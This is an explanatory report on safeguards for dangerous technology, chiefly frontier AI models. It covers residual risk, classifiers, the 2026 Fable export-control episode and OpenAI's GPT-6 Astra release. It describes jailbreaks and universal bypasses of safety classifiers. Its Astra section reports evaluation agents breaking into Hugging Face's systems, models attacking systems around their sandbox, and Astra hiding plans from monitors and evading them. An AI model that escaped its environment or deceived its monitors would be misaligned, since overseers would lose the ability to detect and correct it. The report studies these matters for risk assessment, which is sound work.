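# Safeguards and the judgement that a technology is too dangerous to release

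## What "too dangerous" and "safeguard" mean

Developers, governments and critics sometimes judge a technology too dangerous to release, but it then reaches the public anyway with safeguards added. A safeguard, or guardrail, is a control added to a technology to prevent harmful use or behaviour without removing the underlying capability. The practice is older than artificial intelligence (AI), with a history in recombinant DNA, nuclear materials and opioid drugs. These are all dual-use technologies, meaning they have both beneficial and harmful uses. Much of the current argument concerns frontier AI models, the most capable systems from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

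People who agree that a technology is hazardous still disagree about how an available safeguard should affect the judgement that it is too dangerous to release. Some count only the risk that remains once the safeguard is working. Others think a capability that needs safeguards is still too dangerous. Others say the critics overstated the danger or want the safeguards in the wrong place. Still others think releasing the technology without a safeguard is less excusable when one would be easy to add. Part of the disagreement arises because people use "too dangerous" for claims of very different strength.

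### Three claims in one phrase

The strongest claim is that a technology is too dangerous to build, because it can cause harm before release through the developer's own use, through theft, or through an AI system that acts in ways nobody intended. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios, citing unnamed sources, that some insiders want companies to stop training new models entirely. Some politicians want to put the claim into law. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* mentions Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops artificial superintelligence.

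The claim can also be that a model is too dangerous to build until some protection is ready. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. The company first wanted to improve the security of its models' weights (a trained model's parameters) and its standards for alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay precautionary and said no incident had prompted it.

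A weaker claim is that a technology is too dangerous to release to everyone, even with safeguards. The developer may still use it or let selected outsiders use it. Mills describes a debate inside the companies about keeping future frontier models for internal use, perhaps with outside access through products for science, mathematics or business. An Anthropic spokesperson answered, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." That reply concerns the dangers of building and using a model, which remain even if the model isn't released to the public.

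The weakest claim is that a technology is too dangerous to release without safeguards. Anyone who makes this claim accepts release once suitable controls exist. Anthropic acted on such a judgement in 2026 when it released one model in two forms. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the public received Fable, which has stricter safeguards, and vetted organisations received Mythos, which has fewer.

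A filter on users' requests directly addresses the claim that a model is too dangerous to release without safeguards. If the filter is good enough, it may also address the claim that the model is too dangerous to release to the public. It doesn't address the concerns of someone who thinks the model should not exist, because the harms that person fears don't come from users' requests.

### Hazard, inherent risk and residual risk

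Safety engineers distinguish between hazard and risk, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A hazard is something's capacity to cause harm, however likely that harm is. Risk combines the chance of harm with its size, in given conditions of use. IEEE's *Hazard* traces the formal version of this distinction to ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide on safety in technical standards. *Hazard and Risk*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, gives the example of spilt water, where a barrier round the spill minimises the risk but leaves the hazard in place. IOSH's *Understanding risk assessment* points out that cleaning up the spill removes both.

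HSA accordingly ranks eliminating the hazard first, as when removing lead from petrol ended the risk of chronic lead poisoning for petrol station attendants. Substitution, isolation, engineering controls and working procedures follow, with protective equipment last. Single-use dust masks show why equipment ranks so low. They seal badly against the face, and the false sense of security they give can increase the risk.

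Most AI safeguards resemble the barrier. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) divides protections against misuse into two groups. Some gate a capability, for instance by training the model to refuse, monitoring requests or restricting who may use it. Others shape the capability, either by removing dangerous training data so that the model never gains the harmful knowledge, or by "unlearning", so that it loses it. Only gating is a safeguard in the strict sense, since shaping takes the capability away. It is still unclear how well removing data works, partly because dangerous knowledge is often useful too.

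Inherent risk is the risk with no safeguards in place. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *Inherent Risk* describes it as the risk to an organisation before its managers act to change the severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, or, in NIST's *residual risk* entry, after "security measures have been applied".

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, draws a practical rule from the distinction. A strong control lowers the residual risk but does not change the system's inherent classification, which determines how much evidence the control needs. If the possible harm is severe or irreversible, an assessor may credit a control only after measuring its effectiveness. The assessor must also record the residual risk as an upper bound or state that there is no estimate,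 and may not simply assume it is zero. Srivastava, an independent researcher, says nobody has yet validated the method, so the rule states a convention clearly but has not been shown to lead to better decisions.

Someone must then decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) borrows the role of "risk owner" from older safety-critical industries. The risk owner either accepts the risk that cannot be designed out or spends more on reducing it. According to HSA, the risk owner usually stops when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a model is "too dangerous", if one means its inherent risk and the other means its residual risk.

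### Where a safeguard can sit

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm from AI as a chain of events. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails, gains access to an arms manufacturer's files and sells them to a foreign state. A safeguard can interrupt the chain at any stage.

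Developers can build safeguards into a product by training the model to refuse harmful requests or by filtering its inputs and outputs. They can also limit who has access to the capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists both kinds of safeguard, along with monitoring to detect people trying to reach dangerous capabilities and respond before they can cause severe harm.

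Society can also supply safeguards. In the email case, Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer train its staff to spot such messages, let very few of them open sensitive files, and plant misleading documents among the real ones. These measures work whichever model the criminal used, including one with no safeguards of its own. For biological risks, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of screening orders for synthetic DNA. It also cautions that there is little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work against AI-related harm, so relying on society's defences requires as much proof as relying on a filter.

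### Ways to release a model

A developer can do more than either release a technology or withhold it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes deployment decisions as settling whether, how and under what conditions people may use a system. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) set out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and stressed that tighter control can reduce risk but also concentrates power in the developer's hands. Four modes of access cover most of what matters for safeguards.

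| Mode of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The developer's own staff | Change, restrict or delete it |
| Trusted access | Vetted users, with fewer safeguards than the public version has | Monitor use and withdraw access |
| Public with safeguards | Anyone, through an app or a programming interface | Monitor use, update the safeguards and close accounts |
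| Open weights | Anyone, on their own computers | Publish a new version, but not recall the old one |

Trusted access and guarded public release both depend on the developer keeping the model on computers it controls. This approach is known as structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it as offering capabilities through a controlled interface so that the developer can enforce its policies, monitor users and revoke their access. A developer that releases a model's weights loses these controls, because anyone can then run and alter the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can remove safeguards far more easily from open-weight models than from closed ones.

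### How refusal training and classifiers work

Refusal training changes the model itself. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the raters prefer a refusal to a set of weapon instructions, the model learns to refuse. A classifier is a separate AI system that inspects requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a classifier that checks the answer as the model produces it, together with the request, because an answer in coded language can look harmless by itself. To reduce computation, it screens all traffic with a very light detector, which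 reuses signals from the model's internal calculations, and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier. The light detector can tolerate many false alarms because a flag leads only to a closer check, not to a refusal.

### What "easily fitted" can mean

When someone says that a safeguard is easy to fit, they may mean that it takes little work to add, is hard to defeat, or covers the whole hazard. A safeguard can have any one of these properties without the others. A line in the terms of use that forbids all harmful use takes little work to add and covers every misuse, but it will not stop anyone willing to ignore it.

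By Anthropic's own measurements, its classifiers now need little computing and block few harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues reported 23.7% more computing and a 0.38% rise in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues ran their newer system on live traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05%, or one item in 2,000. Not every flag is a false positive (a harmless request that a safeguard blocks), so the false positive rate may be lower still. The newer system also needed less than a fortieth of the computing used by the team's own single-stage design, but that design needed about 50% more than the earlier generation.

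Safeguards can put a company's business at risk as well as use computing power. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all customer data from its strongest models for 30 days to help detect new kinds of cyberattack. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company expected the policy to be unpopular and to pose "real risks to our business success". Customers objected, and in November Anthropic introduced a version that lets business customers hold the records themselves.

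A bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A safeguard is hard to defeat if bypasses are hard to find. A bypass is universal if it works across a whole class of harmful tasks. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system built by Cunningham and colleagues, and none found a universal bypass that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is encouraging, but it shows only what those testers failed to find in that time, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that "no defenses are perfectly robust".

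The developers trained and tested these classifiers only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The tests did not cover requests for help with a cyberattack, for which a developer would need to train and test other classifiers. They also did not cover harm that a model causes without a malicious user.

### A worked example

An invented case shows how much depends on the size of the harm. Srivastava breaks the expected loss from misuse into the probability of an attempt, the probability that it succeeds despite the controls, and the average severity when it does. Over a year this becomes:

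expected loss = attempts × share that succeed × loss per incident

Suppose people make 1,000 harmful attempts a year with some technology, and 1% succeed. The expected number of incidents is 10 a year. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, ten get past it, 1% of those succeed, and the expected number falls to 0.1.

| Loss per incident | Expected yearly loss, no safeguard | Expected yearly loss, with safeguard |
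|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100 million | $1 million |
| $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $100 billion |

If the technology brings $50 million of benefit a year, release without the safeguard would do more harm than good in the upper row, and release with it would do far more good than harm. In the lower row, the same safeguard also removes 99% of the loss, but the remaining $100 billion is still 2,000 times the benefit, so release would still do more harm than good. To bring that loss down to $1 million, the safeguard could let through only one attempt in ten million.

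Such performance is hard to prove. Under the standard formula for a test with no failures, which Srivastava gives, 299 clean trials support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below one in ten million with the same confidence takes about 30 million clean trials. In both cases, the trials must be independent and resemble real attacks.

An average also doesn't show how losses vary from year to year. With 0.1 expected incidents, about nine years in ten pass without any, so a run of quiet years is weak evidence that the safeguard is adequate. Srivastava therefore asks assessors to examine a "stressed" loss as well, which is the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, whatever its probability. In the lower row, that loss is at least $1 trillion with or without the safeguard.

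The number of attempts will also change. A visible safeguard may discourage some attackers. But if it also persuades the developer to open the technology to many more people, and attempts rise from 1,000 to 100,000, the expected number of incidents returns to 10. The calculation also holds only if the safeguard fails for one attempt at a time. A universal bypass, once its finder shares it, can make the safeguard fail for everyone at once.

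## One model withheld, released, withdrawn and restored: Claude Mythos and Fable in 2026

Between April and July 2026, Anthropic's most capable AI models passed through three of the four modes of access. The company gave the first, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. In June it offered the public a comparable model with safeguards, withdrew it three days later after a US government order, and restored it on 1 July. The models did not become less capable, so the case shows how a judgement about release can change while the hazard stays roughly the same.

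### Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model whose skill with code also made it very good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers use to break in. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine that ran it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. Anthropic said the maintainers had since fixed both.

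In its announcement, Anthropic wrote, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", but it did not use the words "too dangerous". Its "eventual goal" was for users to "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale", which it said required progress on safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It planned to try new safeguards first on a less risky model from its Opus line. In the system card, the technical and safety report on the model, Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities".

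Anthropic was therefore claiming only that the model was too dangerous to release without adequate safeguards. It had not said that nobody should have the capability, and it was already giving outsiders access to the model. The April text set no standard for the safeguards and named nobody outside the company to judge them. When Anthropic referred back to this commitment in June, it described a stricter condition, that the safeguards be strong enough to "reliably prevent misuse".

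The outsiders received the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. It began with eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In October 2026 Anthropic moved the members into a larger, three-tier scheme through which security professionals can apply for models with fewer blocks.

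Anthropic argued that the programme was needed because similar capabilities would soon spread to people less committed to using them safely, and defenders needed a head start. Giving defenders time is a different reason to withhold a model than lacking a good filter. Once a maintainer fixes a vulnerability, attackers cannot use it against updated systems, whichever model they have. The danger Anthropic saw in April may have shrunk somewhat by June because defenders had fixed software, although the company justified its June release by the strength of its safeguards.

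### One model in two versions

On 9 June, nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic calls them "two configurations of a new large language model" in their joint system card. Neither is Mythos Preview, the model from April, but the company said users would find Mythos 5 comparable to it, or somewhat stronger, in most cases.

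| Version | Released | Who could use it at launch | Main protection against misuse in cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Glasswing partners and other selected organisations | Choice of users |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Glasswing partners | Choice of users, with the cyber filters lifted |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | Anyone | Classifiers that pass requests to a weaker model |

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted how quickly the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. Anthropic said it had spent the intervening months improving the safeguards and that they were now robust enough. The new model was at least as capable as the old one, so the company could not have justified the change by saying the model was less dangerous.

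Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers that screen for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When they flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answers instead of Fable, and the user gets a notice of the switch. Anthropic set the classifiers broadly, so most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8. It reported that more than 95% of sessions still involved no switch, and that Fable performed about as well as Mythos 5 in those sessions.

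If the classifiers catch a harmful request, the attacker gets only the help Opus 4.8 would give, and that model was already on public sale. If they miss it, the attacker may get the help of a Mythos-class model. Anthropic had other defences behind the classifiers, including training the model to decline dangerous requests and searching past conversations for patterns of misuse, but much of the difference between Fable and an unguarded Mythos still depended on how often the classifiers missed harmful requests.

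Anthropic reported that the classifiers missed very little. In its tests, they kept Fable from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, although nobody in those tests was trying to evade them. Outside testers who did try had found no universal bypass, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. The company wrote that preventing universal bypasses completely was probably impossible and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them widely. Anthropic called Fable "safe for general use" while accepting that some bypasses would succeed.

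### The export-control directive

On 2 June, a week before the launch, the Trump administration issued an executive order on testing the most advanced models before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order did not create a licence. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times about the planned release and officials had not objected.

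On Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Amazon was a Glasswing partner, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers. At least five other companies called the administration that evening and the next morning. On Friday officials pressed Anthropic to take the model down. Early that evening Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a letter that put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

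The letter barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. As Nolan reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the US government had never used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the order, so outsiders know its contents mainly from Anthropic and press reports.

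Officials gave their reasons through the press, mostly anonymously. One told Axios (*Scoop*, 12 June 2026) that a company's claim to have bypassed the safeguards had raised national security concerns in the administration, and that Anthropic would not pause the release. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave his account publicly on X. According to Tom's Hardware, he claimed that the bypass had breached the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. Sacks also said that the administration had asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly when Amodei refused. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the National Security Agency (NSA) had examined Amazon's findings and concluded that the guardrails could be bypassed.

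Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed source for a further reason, which was that officials suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised this with the company, and Albergotti could not establish how officials had learned of it or which group they meant.

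These officials disagreed on what would make the model acceptable again. Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the bypass. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. A better classifier would meet Sacks's condition but not the other one, which concerns the defences of potential targets. An official also told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were below Mythos's level, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration first. That rule is based on a model's capability, whereas the complaint against Fable was that a safeguard had failed.

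The two sides also disagreed about how Anthropic had behaved. A senior official accused it of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). A source close to the company replied that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. The source said that when officials first called, they demanded that Anthropic remove the model within 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat. The conversations were private, and the two accounts conflict on whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix the flaw.

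### What the bypass exposed

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied mainly that the bypass had given nobody anything new, because other public models could do the same things. It also called the bypass narrow, and argued that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all frontier model releases if the same standard applied to every developer. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

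Two weeks later, Anthropic published a comparison of Fable with other models in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's report had shown Fable identifying several software vulnerabilities and writing code that demonstrated how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration.

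This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. If an attacker could get the same results from a model already on sale, getting them from Fable made the attacker no more dangerous. Some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents and that the model had been doing ordinary defensive work. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also described the reported capabilities as not cutting-edge. Dozens of cybersecurity experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts*.

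The comparison covers only the results in Amazon's report, not what a determined attacker might have obtained by taking the same bypass further. Administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround opened the full cyber abilities of Mythos, but the article offers no evidence beyond their word. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos. To settle the matter, independent testers would have to try the original bypass on harder and more harmful tasks and publish what they found. Amazon declined to discuss its findings publicly.

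Anthropic's account of its classifiers suggests that both sides could have been partly right. The company deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless, so that only those that look clearly safe get through, and it made this safety margin wider for Fable than for any earlier release. It says the bypass reached a borderline behaviour of this kind, which was unlikely to do damage. If so, the safeguard failed to block something Anthropic meant it to block, but the failure gave attackers very little. An official who knew only that someone had got past the filter could not have told whether the breach was serious, and the industry had no agreed scale for rating how severe a bypass was.

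No one knows whether harm would have followed if Fable had stayed available. The public had it for about three days, and Anthropic said it had received no report of a worrying bypass that led to a harmful result. But three days is a short time for an attack to be planned, carried out and traced to a model, and the suspension ended the chance to observe more. The controls may have prevented a serious attack that used the bypass. If no such attack was coming, they took a widely used product away from its customers for nearly three weeks without making anyone safer.

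### The return

The government eased the controls in stages, beginning with the less filtered version. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Lutnick found that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies were approved. Since Mythos 5 has its cyber filters lifted for these partners, the most important safeguard here was the choice of who could use it.

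Fable took longer because anyone could use it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 27 June that some agencies had already judged it safe to return, while the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet approved it. For a time, parts of the same government held different views of the same model with the same safeguards available.

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends those requests to Opus 4.8. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, either the remaining gap in the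 original safeguards mattered a great deal to the government, or something besides the new classifier helped to change its mind.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it. Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but wrote on LinkedIn that the affair illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

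Before the model's return, Anthropic reported changes to the classifier and new commitments to the government, but no reduction in the underlying model's capabilities. The government therefore changed its judgement as the protections around the model changed, as the company itself had between April and June. It is harder to tell how much the classifier contributed to the government's change of mind, because the new commitments and two weeks of daily contact with officials came in the same period.

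## The view that only the remaining risk matters

On the view that release should depend on residual risk alone, "too dangerous to release" describes a technology together with its safeguards and its users, and it stops being true once the safeguards are good enough. Anyone who thinks the protections around Fable 5 justified its return already accepts much of this view. In this report, "release by mitigation" means releasing a hazardous capability because someone judges its safeguards sufficient. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have written policies based on this idea.

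### Why residual risk might be what counts

The harm a technology does depends on the form in which it reaches people, including any safeguards. A model that can write an attack on a hospital's computers harms the hospital only if someone gets it to write the attack or it carries one out itself. If safeguards reliably prevent both, the hospital is as safe as it would be with a model that lacked the skill. A rule based on capability alone would still forbid the guarded model, and it might permit a weaker model with no safeguards that could do more harm.

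Refusing to release a technology also harms people, though they are harder to identify. A model that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who maintain the software, as Anthropic's partners showed when they used Mythos Preview to repair old flaws. If a developer withholds such a model, some of those flaws stay open until somebody else finds them. A ban gives up all of this benefit, while a safeguard that blocks most attackers and few defenders keeps much of it.

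A conditional rule also gives developers a reason to build safeguards. Under a permanent ban, a company would gain little by paying for better safeguards, because the ban would stay in place regardless. Under unconditional permission, it could sell the model without them. If the company may release the model only once the safeguards are adequate, every month of delay costs it money, and it needs the safety team's work to release the model.

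### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop this kind of rule in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer will delay its deployment or development until protections Y are in place. Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire.

His main example is a model that could guide a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model reaches the tripwire if it would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer may then deploy it only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also store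 the model's weights so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

Testing directly whether a model has reached this tripwire would require novices to make and release real weapons, so nobody can do it. Researchers can ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but such studies are slow and expensive. In 2024 most developers relied on simpler tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that fails easy questions is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may still be unable to guide a novice through the practical work. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer by adding protections when tests show that a model is near the tripwire. A team of attackers would test the protections and approve them only if it could not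 defeat them.

Karnofsky thinks the rule could appeal to people who disagree about how fast AI will progress. Those who expect dangerous capabilities soon would expect the rule to bring protections soon, while those who doubt that such capabilities will ever arrive would expect it to require little beyond the testing. He also hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have strong protections because they cannot sell their best models without them. Anthropic had said that several of its teams needed to hire much faster to have protections ready in time, which is some evidence that such a deadline affects spending.

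Karnofsky designed the rule for catastrophes that a developer can foresee and prevent, and he thinks it works less well for harms that build up through many small incidents. He also sees a case against publishing the weights of a model that has reached the weapons tripwire, because users could remove its safeguards. For less severe risks, he leaves open whether the benefits of open models would justify releasing them.

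In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu, accepted a similar rule in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also promised to continue developing or deploying a model only if they judged that "residual risks would stay below the thresholds", and to stop entirely if no mitigation could achieve that. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, welcomed the pledge.

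The Seoul text adopts the residual-risk view almost word for word, but it lets the companies choose their own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". The companies also assess their own mitigations. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise while accepting very different risks.

### The rule in company policy

OpenAI first applied the rule through a scoring system in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which set out four levels of risk, from low to critical, for each of four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and a model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI would run the same tests on two versions of a model, one with mitigations and one without them that was tuned to bring out the dangerous skill. The score before mitigation determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model from theft, and the score after mitigation determined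 whether it could release the model. OpenAI could therefore release a model that scored critical without mitigations if the mitigations brought the score down to medium.

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the method of rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model, which its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls a "flawed approach". One weakness is that a model trained to refuse will do badly on a test of weapons knowledge because it declines to answer, but a user with a working bypass may still get the knowledge out of it. OpenAI now judges the capability and the safeguards separately.

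| | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI rates | Risk before and after mitigation | Capability, then the strength of the safeguards |
| Condition for release | A score of medium or below after mitigation | At High or Critical, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | A score of high or below after mitigation | At Critical, sufficient safeguards during development as well; OpenAI halts development until it has specified them |

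OpenAI classes a capability as High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and as Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. To show that its safeguards protect against malicious users, OpenAI can argue that these users will not be able to get the model's help, that monitoring will stop them before the harm becomes unacceptable, or that only trustworthy people have access.

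The new approach measures safeguards more sensibly, but its standard for release is vaguer. OpenAI attaches no number to "sufficiently minimize", whereas the earlier standard, a score of medium, was a fixed point on a published scale. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, welcomed the clearer structure but objected that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". An upper bound on the residual risk, which Srivastava's method requires, would give outsiders something to check.

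Anthropic modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy loosely on the US biosafety levels, which set precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Its AI safety levels (ASLs) require stricter protections as models become more capable. As Karnofsky described the policy in 2024, ASL-3 required strong measures against misuse and enough security to make theft by criminals unlikely and theft by states expensive. Anthropic promised to pause deployment and development if necessary to keep these commitments.

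### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was a much harder test of the rule, because no earlier OpenAI model had reached Critical. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. It was already dealing with a serious failure from July, when agents running one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

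*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI on 18 August 2026, reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company had also isolated its research computers more strictly and expanded the monitoring of its models. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

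On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. It had also used flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control. In the same post, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It released the model two days later.

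In tests with attempted bypasses, Astra did not refuse 8.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 41% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring could still stop an attacker who got past the model's refusals. OpenAI also limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that these interruptions could affect tasks unrelated to security.

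OpenAI also had to consider attacks that the model might start by itself. It gave its models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and watched whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Although Astra appeared better behaved, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it was harder to monitor than Sol, so one of the safeguards for catching bad behaviour had become less dependable. Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, and it sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when testers told it to.

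These results show considerable progress over Sol, but the rule requires the remaining risk to be low, and a much improved model can still fall short of that. To estimate the risk from misuse, an outsider would need to know how often determined attackers got past all the layers together and how much harm they could then do. The 1 September post gives neither figure, nor the level of risk at which OpenAI would have refused to release the model.

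It is also unclear how closely OpenAI followed its own framework. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and that it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards for that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still under way. OpenAI stopped some training but continued other work under stricter controls while it decided what Astra required. It described the safeguards it required for release in the same post that announced Astra had met them, so outsiders could not examine that standard before the company applied it.

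Still, the rule led OpenAI to give up training time, spend computing power on monitoring and keep the most dangerous capabilities from most users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company had held back to meet its safety standards.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

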